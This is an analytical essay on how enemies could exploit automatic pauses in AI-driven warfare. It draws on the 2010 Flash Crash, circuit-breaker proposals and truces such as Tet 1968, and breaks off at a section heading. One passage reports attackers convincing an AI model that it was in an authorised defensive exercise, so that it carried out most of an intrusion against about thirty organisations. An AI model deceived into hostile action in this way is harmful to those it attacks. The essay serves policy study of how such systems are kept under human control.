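# How Pauses in Automated Warfare Could Be Exploited

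## Why automated forces might be paused, and how a pause can be exploited

A pause, or halt, in automated warfare is a temporary stop or restriction of what a military force or one of its systems does, after which it is due to resume. Some analysts want pauses to start automatically because they worry about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Two opposing sets of these weapons could react to each other so fast that a small clash becomes a large one before anyone can intervene, which analysts call a flash war. As a remedy, they borrow the circuit breaker from stock exchanges, a rule that automatically imposes a pause when a measured quantity crosses a set level. Brown, Gould and Hamilton have proposed a circuit breaker for the battlefield. The event, signal or level that starts a pause is called its trigger.

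An enemy can learn the rule that triggers a pause and exploit it. Nobody has yet reported two opposing autonomous forces pausing under such a rule, so nearly all the evidence about this danger comes from analogies with truces, stock markets, railways, driverless cars and air defence. The idea of a flash war is itself an analogy with the flash crash, which hit American markets for a few minutes in May 2010.

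### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points during the day before recovering to close 348 points down, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010). Traders had been nervous since the morning about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one institution used a trading program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion, as the futures regulator Chilton recounted in *Crash Cart* (2010).

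The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what followed. The seller's program set its pace by trading volume alone, selling more contracts when other people traded more, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same seller had earlier taken more than five hours over a sale of that size, partly by hand.

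High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. When they held more than they wanted, they sold aggressively. Their selling raised the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. Soon the high-frequency firms were trading the same contracts among themselves. A blog digest, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), cites the official report's figure that contracts changed hands 27,000 times in 14 seconds for a net purchase of about 200. The price of the futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

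On this account, each program followed its owner's instructions, and the programs reacted to one another in a feedback loop. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the trade doubted this, under a headline suggesting that the frantic passing of contracts was a red herring. If they were right, the crash is better evidence for how fast automated markets can fall than for feedback between programs, and the flash war argument depends on both.

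E-Mini futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds, according to the regulators' report. The stock market's circuit breakers, in place since 1988, did not trip because the market as a whole had not fallen far enough. Meanwhile, individual shares traded at what the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, called "clearly irrational prices". Five weeks later the SEC (2010) approved halts for single stocks. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, to give buyers time to appear and settle on a sensible price. In September the SEC (2010) extended the rule to the thousand companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds.

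In 2012, the SEC approved replacing that design with one that blocks trades outside a moving price band but allows them inside it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reported that the band was 5% for the most heavily traded securities and 10% for the rest, with a five-minute pause reserved for larger moves. A pause can therefore restrict some actions and permit others, which matters a good deal for weapons.

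### From markets to weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, observed in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. He explained his reasoning further on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. A military whose rival reacts faster comes under pressure to take people out of its own decisions, even if it distrusts the machines. It can test its systems at home, but not how they will behave against the enemy's. Soldiers can also follow an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", but Scharre doubts that an AI system would reliably understand it in the same way.

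*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If a similar machine on the other side of the border responded in the same way, the result would be a flash war.

How close this is depends on what armies have fielded. In October 2025, Scharre thought isolated autonomous weapons would probably appear within five to ten years and small swarms within 15 to 20. He thought combat too fast for people to manage might come in 30 or 40 years, and much sooner in cyberspace. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, written in March 2026, he still expected the change to take decades.

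The war in Ukraine has already moved faster than the early part of that timetable. In the same month as the interview, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that picks its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. AI can also steer a drone through the last stretch of its flight after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Trench Art reported that this technology spread across Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and its mid-range ones in 2026. By August 2026 Ukraine had more than 70 AI and computer vision systems at the front, and new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones were recognising targets on board, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

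People still choose most targets. Ukraine's Avengers system searches video for Russian equipment, but humans check each target. Defence is more automated. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus, an interceptor drone meant to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception.

The strongest claim of autonomous attacks on people concerns a single test. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, according to whom ten drones reportedly cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some with no human involved in the decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons.

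In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. This is not a flash war, which is feared between armed rivals who are still at peace, or nearly so. Russia and Ukraine were fighting at full intensity before their drones could make any decisions, so a machine's mistake there could do little to escalate the war.

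### Three ways to exploit a pause

Suppose that two rival states patrol a strait with armed, uncrewed boats. The northern state has fitted its boats with a circuit breaker that makes them all hold fire for ten minutes if together they fire more than 20 shots in a minute.

An opponent can strike during the pause. For example, two boats collide in fog and shooting starts. When the count passes 20, the northern boats stop firing for ten minutes. The southern commander did not plan any of this but knows the rule, and uses the ten minutes to sink the northern patrol. A more cautious commander might hold fire and move boats into better positions, leaving the north weaker after the pause but with no attack to protest.

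An opponent can also cause a halt by deliberately setting off the other side's trigger, which is called an induced halt. For example, the southern navy wants to land troops on an island in the strait, so it sends a few cheap decoys at the northern patrol. The patrol fires 21 shots at them, which triggers its halt, and the landing craft cross while it is paused. The attacker chooses when the halt happens and pays only for the decoys. Raising the limit to 200 shots would make this more expensive, but it would also let a real flash war go much further before anything stopped it.

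The last exploit happens before the halt. Suppose both navies have the same breaker, both are certain to obey it, and the count stands at 15. Each commander expects a halt within seconds, and expects any ship still afloat when it comes to be safe for ten minutes, or permanently if diplomats use the pause to settle the dispute. Each therefore fires everything at once. The count passes 20, and the halt comes only after the damage is done. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which people who expect a halt act early and so bring it on. They have looked for it in China's stock market in January 2016, among other places.

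These exploits need different remedies. A referee able to stop both navies at the same instant would prevent strikes during the halt and remove most of the advantage of inducing one, since the landing craft would have to stop too. But the referee could not prevent the rush before the halt, and might make it worse, because a halt certain to bind gives both commanders a firmer deadline.

### Why a war is harder to halt than a market

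Stock exchanges have that referee, because a trade goes through only when an exchange's computers match a buyer with a seller. The exchange can stop everyone by ceasing to match orders, without any trader's agreement. Regulators still needed a rule covering all the exchanges, because on 6 May arbitrageurs had moved from one venue to the next within minutes. Schapiro argued that the new rule would make "all markets pause simultaneously".

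A combatant can fire without anyone else's consent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre compared warfare with stock exchanges, which can halt trading, and concluded, "There's no good way to do that in warfare." He knew of no way to call a timeout, and although he found a speed limit on war appealing, he could not see how to impose one in practice.

States have not come close to creating an authority that could stop two armies in the same second. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, met in Geneva and failed to open negotiations on legal rules. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Jurist's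 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Even a full treaty on the weapons would not have come close to creating an authority of this kind. Without such an authority, each side has to decide for itself to pause, and trust or check that the other has done the same.

Trading halts have other advantages over military pauses. The price that triggers a halt is public and the same for everybody, whereas each army counts shots or incoming drones with its own sensors, which an enemy can fool. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, under a procedure the SEC clarified when it widened the single-stock halts, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. Finally, a five-minute halt helps a falling share by giving new buyers, who have no quarrel with the seller, time to come in, while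 a pause of the same length between two navies helps whichever prepares better.

### The exploitable window

How much an opponent can gain depends on the exploitable window: the time during which a paused side responds more weakly or slowly than its opponent can act. The window need not match the length of the pause. If the paused side may resume early when someone attacks it, the window has three parts:

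exploitable window = time to notice the attack + time to authorise a response + time to restart

Noticing takes longer if sensors were switched off for the pause, or if commanders have relaxed because they believe the other side has paused too. The time needed for authorising depends on whether a local officer may lift the halt or staff must first find and brief a minister. Restarting includes everything the machines must do before they can fight again, such as restoring data links and returning to position.

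If the northern navy needs one minute to notice an attack, four to authorise a restart and two to carry it out, its window is seven minutes. If the southern boats can open fire three minutes after the north could first have seen them coming, they can shoot for four minutes without return fire. If the rule forbids an early restart, the northern boats cannot fire until the ten-minute pause ends and they have taken two more minutes to restart.

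A seven-minute pause can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the weapon the attacker uses. Scharre roughly estimated that a missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive, depending on range, and that a ground invasion would take days at the least. A navy that saw a missile launch at once could be back in action 13 minutes before the missile arrived. But he also noted that Russian cyberattacks had in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and an attack that fast would be over before the pause ended.

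Engineers describe this choice as one between fail-safe and fail-operational design. A fail-safe machine stops or goes to a harmless state when something goes wrong, like a lift whose brakes grip when the cable snaps. A fail-operational machine keeps its essential functions running, like an airliner that flies on after losing an engine. Trading in a share can stop safely, but a navy can do so only if nobody is about to attack.

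The proposed defence-preserving pause would therefore stop attacks but leave sensors and self-defence working. Working sensors shorten the time needed to notice an attack, and weapons that stay powered and linked need almost no time to restart. The time needed to authorise a response is harder to deal with. If the boats must ask a person before defending themselves, the opponent keeps most of the window. If they may fire back without asking, as the Octopus does against drones, the window nearly closes, but machines are again responding to each other at full speed, and a boat that mistakes a drifting decoy for an attack can restart the exchange that the pause had stopped.

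## A proposed circuit breaker for the battlefield

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a military circuit breaker in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* (2025). Brown commands a US infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician and former investment analyst, and Hamilton is a lecturer at Oxford who has been a bond trader and an artilleryman.

They doubt that human supervision alone can prevent a flash war. In one of their examples, an AI system warns commanders that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land joining Poland to Lithuania, and suggests several responses. The commanders have only minutes, too little time to verify the warning or consult their plans, so they will probably follow the system's advice. A system designed to maximise the chance of winning may well recommend escalation, because escalating looks like the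 better choice whatever the enemy does. If the enemy's system works the same way, both sides escalate and both end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The breaker would depend on an "escalation metric", a single measure of how fast a conflict is growing. It could combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. An arms treaty would require a breaker tied to this metric in every military AI system, including software that only advises commanders. If the metric rose too fast, every breaker would trip, temporarily pausing or reducing offensive action. Surveillance and target-finding systems would keep running so commanders could follow events and decide what to do next.

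Brown, Gould and Hamilton do not specify the metric's weights, the trigger level or the length of the pause. They suggest that the Pentagon's AI office could test such details in simulations. Leaving the sensors on would shorten the exploitable window, but it would also let each side spend the pause choosing targets to strike when it ends.

### Staying below the trigger

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that the breaker could favour an aggressor who achieves the main objectives without tripping it. As an invented example, suppose that the index gains one point for every 100 extra combatants, 20 for each new front and 10 for each new type of weapon. It counts both sides together, and the breaker trips when the total rises by 50 points within an hour.

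An attacker who sends in 2,000 troops and opens one new front every hour adds 40 points an hour. After four hours the index has risen by 160 points and 8,000 more troops are fighting on four new fronts, but the breaker has not tripped. By contrast, a feint with a few cheap drones at each of three new places adds 60 points within minutes and freezes the opponent's offence, although the drones pose little threat. The attacker's own AI systems freeze too, but an attacker who planned the halt can fight with infantry and crewed artillery, which have no breaker.

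The slow advance can still put the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender's response also counts towards the index. People can follow an attack that takes four hours, and the defender is free to respond until the breaker trips, but the side that moves first uses up most of the allowance. While the attacker is adding 40 points an hour, a counter-attack by 1,000 troops adds the last ten and trips the breaker. The halt then stops the counter-attack and leaves the attacker holding the captured ground.

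Changing the trigger makes one exploit harder and the other easier. A trigger of 30 points would catch the attacker who gains 40 an hour, but a feint would need drones at only two places. With a trigger of 80, the feint would need drones at four places, but an attacker could gain 79 points an hour without triggering a pause. Adding a limit on the rise over a whole day would help more. With a daily limit of 100 points, the slow attacker would get only two and a half hours. However, ordinary fighting could use up most of that limit by the afternoon, and a very small feint would then be enough. Hiding the trigger might hinder both exploits, but it would be hard to do because both sides must build the rule into their weapons.

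Brown, Gould and Hamilton reply that the metric could take account of subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. The second idea is a problem because a flash war consists largely of responses. When two border systems mistake each other's warning shots for attacks, each classes its own fire as defence. If defensive fire does not count towards the index, the breaker may ignore most of the shots in the kind of exchange it is meant to stop. If it does count, the defender is again left with the last ten points.

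They also argue that the breaker would be worth having even if defenders sometimes lost a battle because of it, since it would keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. This could well be right on average. If a flash war did 100 times as much damage as a lost skirmish, the breaker would reduce total damage even if opponents exploited it to win 50 skirmishes for every war it prevented. But opponents would exploit it more often once they saw that doing so worked, and some losses are hard to reverse. A state that loses an island during a halt may be able to recover it only by starting the war that the breaker had just prevented. Both sides would benefit from avoiding a war, but only one would lose the island, so a state that expects to be the victim has little reason to sign.

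*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a work on what to do when people lose control of an AI system, recommends circuit breakers for accidents, in which events move too fast or depend on each other too closely. Against an adversary, it recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until the adversary is contained. The same reasoning applies to war, because a breaker resets quickly and an adversary can wait for it to do so. But in the first minutes of a border clash, neither side may know whether it is facing an accident or an attack, and the numbers of troops, fronts and weapons could be the same in either case.

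### Who would measure the index

Someone would have to estimate the escalation metric during a battle, but armies do not publish how many troops they have in action. Armies could also disagree about whether a raid ten kilometres up the coast is a new front, or whether a swarm of 200 drones counts as 200 combatants or one.

Suppose the northern navy's sensors show a rise of 55 points in the past hour and the southern navy's show 45. If each side obeys its own reading, the north stops and the south goes on shooting. If either side's reading can stop both, each can halt the war whenever it is losing. If both readings must reach 50, each side can veto a pause. Averaging the two gives exactly 50 and trips the breaker, but the south can prevent that by reporting 43. A neutral body could take the measurements instead, but it would need live information about both forces' positions and activities,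 which armies try hardest to conceal.

False data is a danger even to a side that trusts its own instruments. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) recommends "algorithmic circuit breakers" for conflicts between AI systems on computer networks. It also warns that an automated network defence may overreact to harmless events, and that an attacker may manipulate it by corrupting its data. A breaker that relied on similar data would have the same weakness, and an attacker could trip it without sending any drones.

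Brown, Gould and Hamilton's precedent for the treaty is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verify that states destroy their stockpiles. The comparison shows that rivals can agree to intrusive inspections, but an army can change its software in minutes, much faster than it can change a stockpile or a factory. It could pass every inspection with its breakers installed and remove them an hour before it attacked.

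The diplomatic prospects are also poor. Jurist reported that the Geneva conference of November 2026 gave government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could make promises of restraint believable, considers a related device, an "active shield" that would physically prevent an AI-derived weapon from being used for a first strike. It calls the idea speculative and says the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today.

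*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a more modest proposal. Rivals would sign an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and use it to share information about the military machine learning systems they deploy. This could make accidents less likely to escalate. The agreement would not stop two systems that had already begun firing at each other, but it would give an opponent no trigger to exploit.

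### Holding fire until someone authorises it

Instead of relying on the treaty and the shared index, a state can make each of its own weapons wait for permission. Burak Oktenli, a researcher in Washington, proposed this in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Before a high-stakes action, the system would hold for a limited time and abort if authorisation had not arrived by then.

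Oktenli wants to prevent a machine from finishing an action before its supervisor has had time to object, because in that case nobody has really authorised the action. Under the proposed rule, silence would count as refusal. The rule would depend on the stakes, so a drone could move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike that might cause irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval. The mechanism that checks for approval would sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in separate hardware. Oktenli's reason is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion aimed at about thirty organisations. An enemy who can deceive a model in this way can probably also persuade it to ignore its own safeguards.

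Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* contains a similar rule. It would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the engagement, so that a person could understand what the machine was about to do. Though short for a person, that delay can be long for a defender, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 250 metres and a missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover 1.5 kilometres. The group accepts that some missions would need exceptions.

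Under Oktenli's rule, an opponent has no index to stay below, and a feint at one place does not freeze the whole force. The weakness is the link to the person who gives permission. Suppose each northern boat must hold for 15 seconds before firing and wait for a signal from the shore. The southern navy jams the radio and sends its landing craft. Each boat detects the craft, holds, receives no signal and aborts, and does the same at every further attempt. The attacker has induced a halt, because the time needed to authorise a response, one of the three parts of the exploitable window, lasts as long as the jamming.

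Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. It became so effective against drones that some now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, as Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, described for the Modern War Institute in July 2025. Corbett proposes loading the commander's main tasks into the drone before launch. If the drone loses contact, it searches the assigned areas by itself, records the targets' locations, and flies back towards its operator until it can report them. The drone remains useful without firing, which suits reconnaissance better than it suits a boat under attack.

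American policy already favours inaction in some cases. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires confidence that a weapon will end an engagement, or ask an operator before continuing, if it cannot finish within its limits of time and place. The 2012 version explicitly stated that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it was not to attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

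Oktenli addressed the jamming problem in a second article for the Modern War Institute in August 2026. The objection is that if an enemy knows weapons lose permissions when their links or sensors fail, it will jam them continuously to create a sanctuary. Oktenli answers that keeping full permissions would not defeat the jamming and would only let a weapon fire when its target was less certain. Oktenli therefore proposes that a weapon lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. It might no longer be allowed to attack, but could still navigate, track a target and change position. It might also keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent on-board sensors agreed.

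This last provision matters most for the boats. If a boat's radar, cameras and microphones all detect landing craft, it could fire without hearing from the shore. That restores the defence, but it also brings back automatic fire between the two navies, although triggering it falsely would now require fooling several sensors instead of one. Oktenli says that a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition circling near civilians, but leaves the details to those who design and test each weapon.

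In the same article, Oktenli proposes that a weapon lose its permissions immediately and regain them slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new approval. If permissions returned at the first good signal, an enemy could switch the weapon on and off with short bursts of interference. But an enemy could also exploit a waiting period. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal before it may fire again, jamming it for one second in every 25 keeps it from ever firing. The jammer's transmitter is then on for only 4% of the time, which makes it harder to find. Confirmation from a second sensor that the jammer cannot reach would protect the weapon better than a waiting period.

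### Writing human preferences into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University reject stopping for approval. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, they argue, the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano want commanders to build their intentions into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit every decision it makes.

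They describe the opposing view, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, as the standard answer. But Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such requirement, although officials and commentators often cite one.

Annett and Giordano describe their model using terms from signal processing. They sort a machine's behaviour by how quickly it changes and call this spectrum A(f), where f is frequency. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(f), is what the machine actually does.

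On the northern boats, for example, the rule against firing across the middle of the strait could keep its full weight, while the weight on immediate return fire fell as the shooting increased. The boats would answer each shot a little less readily than the last. That might damp the feedback behind a flash war without ever stopping the boats, so an opponent would have no pause to wait for or deadline to beat. A patient opponent could still learn how the weights changed, then fire repeatedly before the real attack to make the boats less responsive.

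The published model, however, tends the other way. Annett and Giordano write in the caption to their diagram that influence moves from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. The start of a flash war would be highly dynamic, so the machines would gain influence just when Brown, Gould and Hamilton would restrain them. The commander's constraints would still apply, but only if someone had foreseen the situation and described it in terms that software can follow. An instruction such as "Defend yourself, but don't start a war" is hard to turn into a set of weights. The article reports no trials, and work on the mathematics for intermediate degrees of control is still under way.

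Even if one side's machines followed their instructions perfectly, that side could not control how the other side's machines reacted. According to regulators, the programs in the Flash Crash all followed their instructions too.

A pause also gives people time to find out what happened and to speak to the other side. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, which presents the same National Defense University model, concedes that friction in military operations used to force "pause, reflection, and accountability" and that AI is reducing that friction. If the northern boats sank a southern patrol by mistake, well-chosen weights might keep them from sinking a second one, but the two governments would still need time to work out what to do about the first.

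## An attack during a truce: Vietnam, Tet 1968

In January 1968 North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas in the South, attacked most of South Vietnam's cities during Tet, the lunar new year. Both sides had announced truces for the holiday, and about half of the South Vietnamese army was on leave. Unlike a circuit breaker, a holiday truce starts on a set date, whatever is happening on the battlefield. The attackers therefore knew months ahead roughly when their opponent would be weakest.

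### Two truces with different hours

The two sides never signed a common truce. Hanoi announced in October 1967 that it would cease fire for seven days, from 1 a.m. on 27 January to 1 a.m. on 3 February, and the Viet Cong announced the same period in November. The United States and South Vietnam planned a 48-hour truce.

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, expected an offensive and wanted no truce. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, had publicly promised one and feared a popular backlash. They settled on 36 hours, from 6 p.m. on 29 January to 6 a.m. on 31 January, according to the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009). The American chiefs of staff had estimated that the enemy could move 3,300 tons of supplies in 36 hours but 14,400 tons in 48, because only the longer truce left time for shipments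 along the coast.

Earlier truces that winter had also shown that a rule permitting a response during a pause does not ensure one. During the 24-hour Christmas truce, American observers spotted at least 750 trucks heading south through North Vietnam. The rules allowed Admiral Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, to order strikes on "abnormally great" resupply, but he ordered none. Before the New Year truce, he told his commanders to count a repeat of the Christmas traffic as abnormally great. His forces then reported 170 violations in 36 hours, and he again held back.

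The same rules kept American troops on full alert. Patrols continued, reconnaissance flights increased, and commanders could resume fighting if their forces' safety required it. This arrangement was close to the defence-preserving pause that some now propose for machines.

South Vietnam's army, by contrast, sent many of its soldiers home. According to *Staying the Course*, the US Army's official history of the period (Villard, 2017), Thieu promised to keep half the army on duty, well above the usual holiday figure of about 20%. Commanders in the far north, who expected an attack, cut leave sharply. Around Saigon about half the troops went home, and in the Mekong Delta, in the far south, about three-quarters did. In all, nearly 400,000 soldiers were away.

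The leaders in Hanoi had counted on this. On 14 January they chose midnight between the first and second days of Tet for the attack. Breaking their own truce pledge might alienate the townspeople they hoped would join an uprising, but according to Villard, they decided that the chance to strike an army at half strength was worth that risk.

### From the first shells to the main assault

To keep the attack secret, Hanoi waited until 28 January to send its southern commands the final order, which gave the date as a day of Tet. The commanders were using calendars that differed by a day, so some prepared to attack on the night of 29 January and others on the night of the 30th. Hanoi sent a correction, but many units near the central coast had already switched off their radios to avoid detection, and they attacked a day early.

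The first mortar shells fell on the coastal city of Nha Trang at 12:40 a.m. on 30 January, less than seven hours into the allied truce. Police there had learned from a captured agent that an attack was coming, but someone in the American chain of command had left their report on a desk. In Qui Nhon, further north, South Vietnamese agents had seized tapes announcing the city's liberation. The province chief imposed a curfew and manned every checkpoint, but the attackers still captured the radio station.

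Thieu, who was at his family's home in the delta, discussed the attacks with his generals by telephone and agreed to cancel the truce. The two governments announced the cancellation at 9:45 a.m., nine hours after the first shells. Of the three parts of the exploitable window, noticing the attack took almost no time, authorising a response took nine hours, and restarting took longest, because the soldiers on leave had to hear the news and then find transport back from other provinces.

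The main assault began at about 3 a.m. on 31 January, 17 hours after the cancellation and three hours before the truce would have expired, so only the premature attacks took place during the allied truce. The allies had formally resumed fighting by the time of the main assault, but most of the missing soldiers in the delta were still waiting for transport.

At least 84,000 troops attacked within two days, by Cosmas's count. They struck five of the six largest cities, 36 of the 44 provincial capitals and 64 district towns. In Saigon, small squads attacked the presidential palace, navy headquarters, the national radio station and the American embassy within about half an hour. The squad at the radio station had brought a propaganda tape to broadcast, but a South Vietnamese officer at the transmitter had cut the line from the studio. In the north, the attackers held most of Hue, the old imperial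 capital, for more than three weeks.

The first month's fighting killed more than 2,100 American and 4,000 South Vietnamese soldiers. The American command estimated that nearly 50,000 attackers also died. Other writers dispute that figure, though Willbanks, in *The Tet Offensive*, agrees that the attackers' losses were heavy. Tens of thousands of civilians died or were injured, including some 3,000 whom the communists massacred in Hue.

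### What limited the damage

Saigon's defence owed much to Lieutenant General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the American forces in the region around the city. The Americans had handed the defence of the city to the South Vietnamese army. They had planned to send 39 battalions towards the Cambodian border, which would have left only 14 American and other allied battalions within 29 miles of the capital by Tet, according to HistoryNet.

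In early January Weyand noticed that his troops near the border were meeting the enemy less often, while enemy headquarters and their main units were exchanging more radio messages. He feared that several regiments had slipped past him. On 10 January he persuaded Westmoreland to bring back 13 battalions, raising the number of American battalions guarding the approaches to Saigon to 27. When the attack came, some of these troops could reach the fighting by road. Armoured cavalry raced down the highway to the battle beside the city's main air base, and a column of armoured carriers reached the headquarters at Long Binh, north-east of the city, before dawn.

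Fighting near the border declined in the weeks before the largest offensive of the war, so the escalation metric that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose would probably have missed the danger that Weyand saw. He took the decline as a warning because it did not fit with the radio traffic.

In the northernmost provinces the allies had cancelled the truce before it began, and fewer soldiers were absent. An American intelligence study made after the offensive found the South Vietnamese units there relatively well prepared. Hue, which is in those provinces, still fell. Nobody had expected to defend the city, and cancelling the truce did little to protect it. Thieu had put off announcing the cancellation until the morning of 29 January, and Westmoreland was concentrating on Khe Sanh, a marine base near the Laotian border that the North Vietnamese had besieged. Willbanks notes that by the end of January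 the northern military zone held more than half of all American combat battalions, but they were preparing for a different battle.

The town of Ca Mau, near the country's southern tip, provides better evidence of how leave affected the defence. Its province chief, Lieutenant Colonel Ngo Xuan Nghi, had not let his men go home. They ambushed two Viet Cong battalions on the outskirts, killed several hundred men and lost very few of their own. Elsewhere in the delta, where most soldiers were away, the attackers fought their way into 10 of the 16 provincial capitals. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of Nghi's decision, because many of the attackers at Ca Mau were boys whom the Viet Cong had drafted only days before.

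The attackers' own plan also helped the defenders. The squads inside the cities expected larger units to relieve them and the population to rise up. The relief often failed to arrive, and the uprising never happened. Secrecy had left local commanders little time to coordinate, and the units that attacked a day early warned the rest of the country.

### Military failure and political effect

The offensive failed militarily. The attackers held none of their objectives for long, and the Viet Cong, who had done much of the fighting in the cities, never completely recovered. But its political effect in the United States favoured the attackers. In November 1967 Westmoreland had told Americans that victory "lies within our grasp", and ten weeks later they watched a battle in the grounds of the American embassy. The shock pushed President Johnson's administration towards winding down its part in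 the war. On 31 March Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not stand for re-election.

Historians disagree about whether Hanoi intended the offensive to influence American opinion. Willbanks cites Tran Van Tra, a senior communist commander in the South, who listed breaking America's will among the offensive's aims. Tra published that list long after the war, when he knew how it had ended. Cosmas doubts that Hanoi's leaders had this aim at all. Whatever Hanoi intended, an attacker who breaks a pause can benefit overall even after losing every battle, so a defence strong enough to win those battles may not deter the attack.

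The truce accounts for only part of the surprise, since a nationwide offensive in an ordinary week would probably have shocked Americans too. In December 1967 American intelligence had cut its estimate of enemy strength from almost 300,000 to 235,000. Westmoreland's intelligence chief later admitted that even if he had known the whole plan, it was so preposterous that he probably could not have convinced anyone. The holiday did leave the South Vietnamese army at half strength, which made it easier for the attackers to get into the towns.

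### Yom Kippur 1973 and Gaza 2025

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Nobody had declared a truce for the day, though the Suez Canal front had been largely quiet since a ceasefire in 1970. Many Israeli soldiers were on leave, and fewer than 500 held the forts along the canal. Egypt's planners chose the date partly for the holiday and partly because they wanted moonlight and a suitable current for the crossing. But the holiday also helped the defenders. Israel relies on reservists, and almost all of them were at home or in a synagogue, close to where the army needed them. The roads were empty, and the government had received a firm warning early that morning, so it could find the reservists and move them quickly. The first reserve units reached the Golan Heights within a day. In South Vietnam, by contrast,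 the Tet holiday had scattered soldiers across the country.

On 18 March 2025 Israel launched air and artillery strikes across Gaza at about 2:30 a.m., ending a ceasefire with Hamas that had begun in January. Gaza's health ministry reported more than 400 people killed, including 263 women and children. Israel said it was targeting Hamas commanders and infrastructure, and had acted because Hamas refused to release more hostages in return for extending the ceasefire. Hamas called the strikes a violation and said it had been ready to begin the second phase of the January agreement. The first phase had expired on 1 March, and Israel argued that the second did not follow automatically. Each side had already accused the other of breaking the terms. Israel's military said it had limited knowledge of the plan to a small circle to achieve surprise. Hamas fired its first rockets in reply two days later,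 saying it had waited to give mediators time to press Israel to stop. Unlike the Tet truce, this ceasefire had no agreed end time, so the two sides disagreed about whether it was still in force.

### Scheduled pauses for machines

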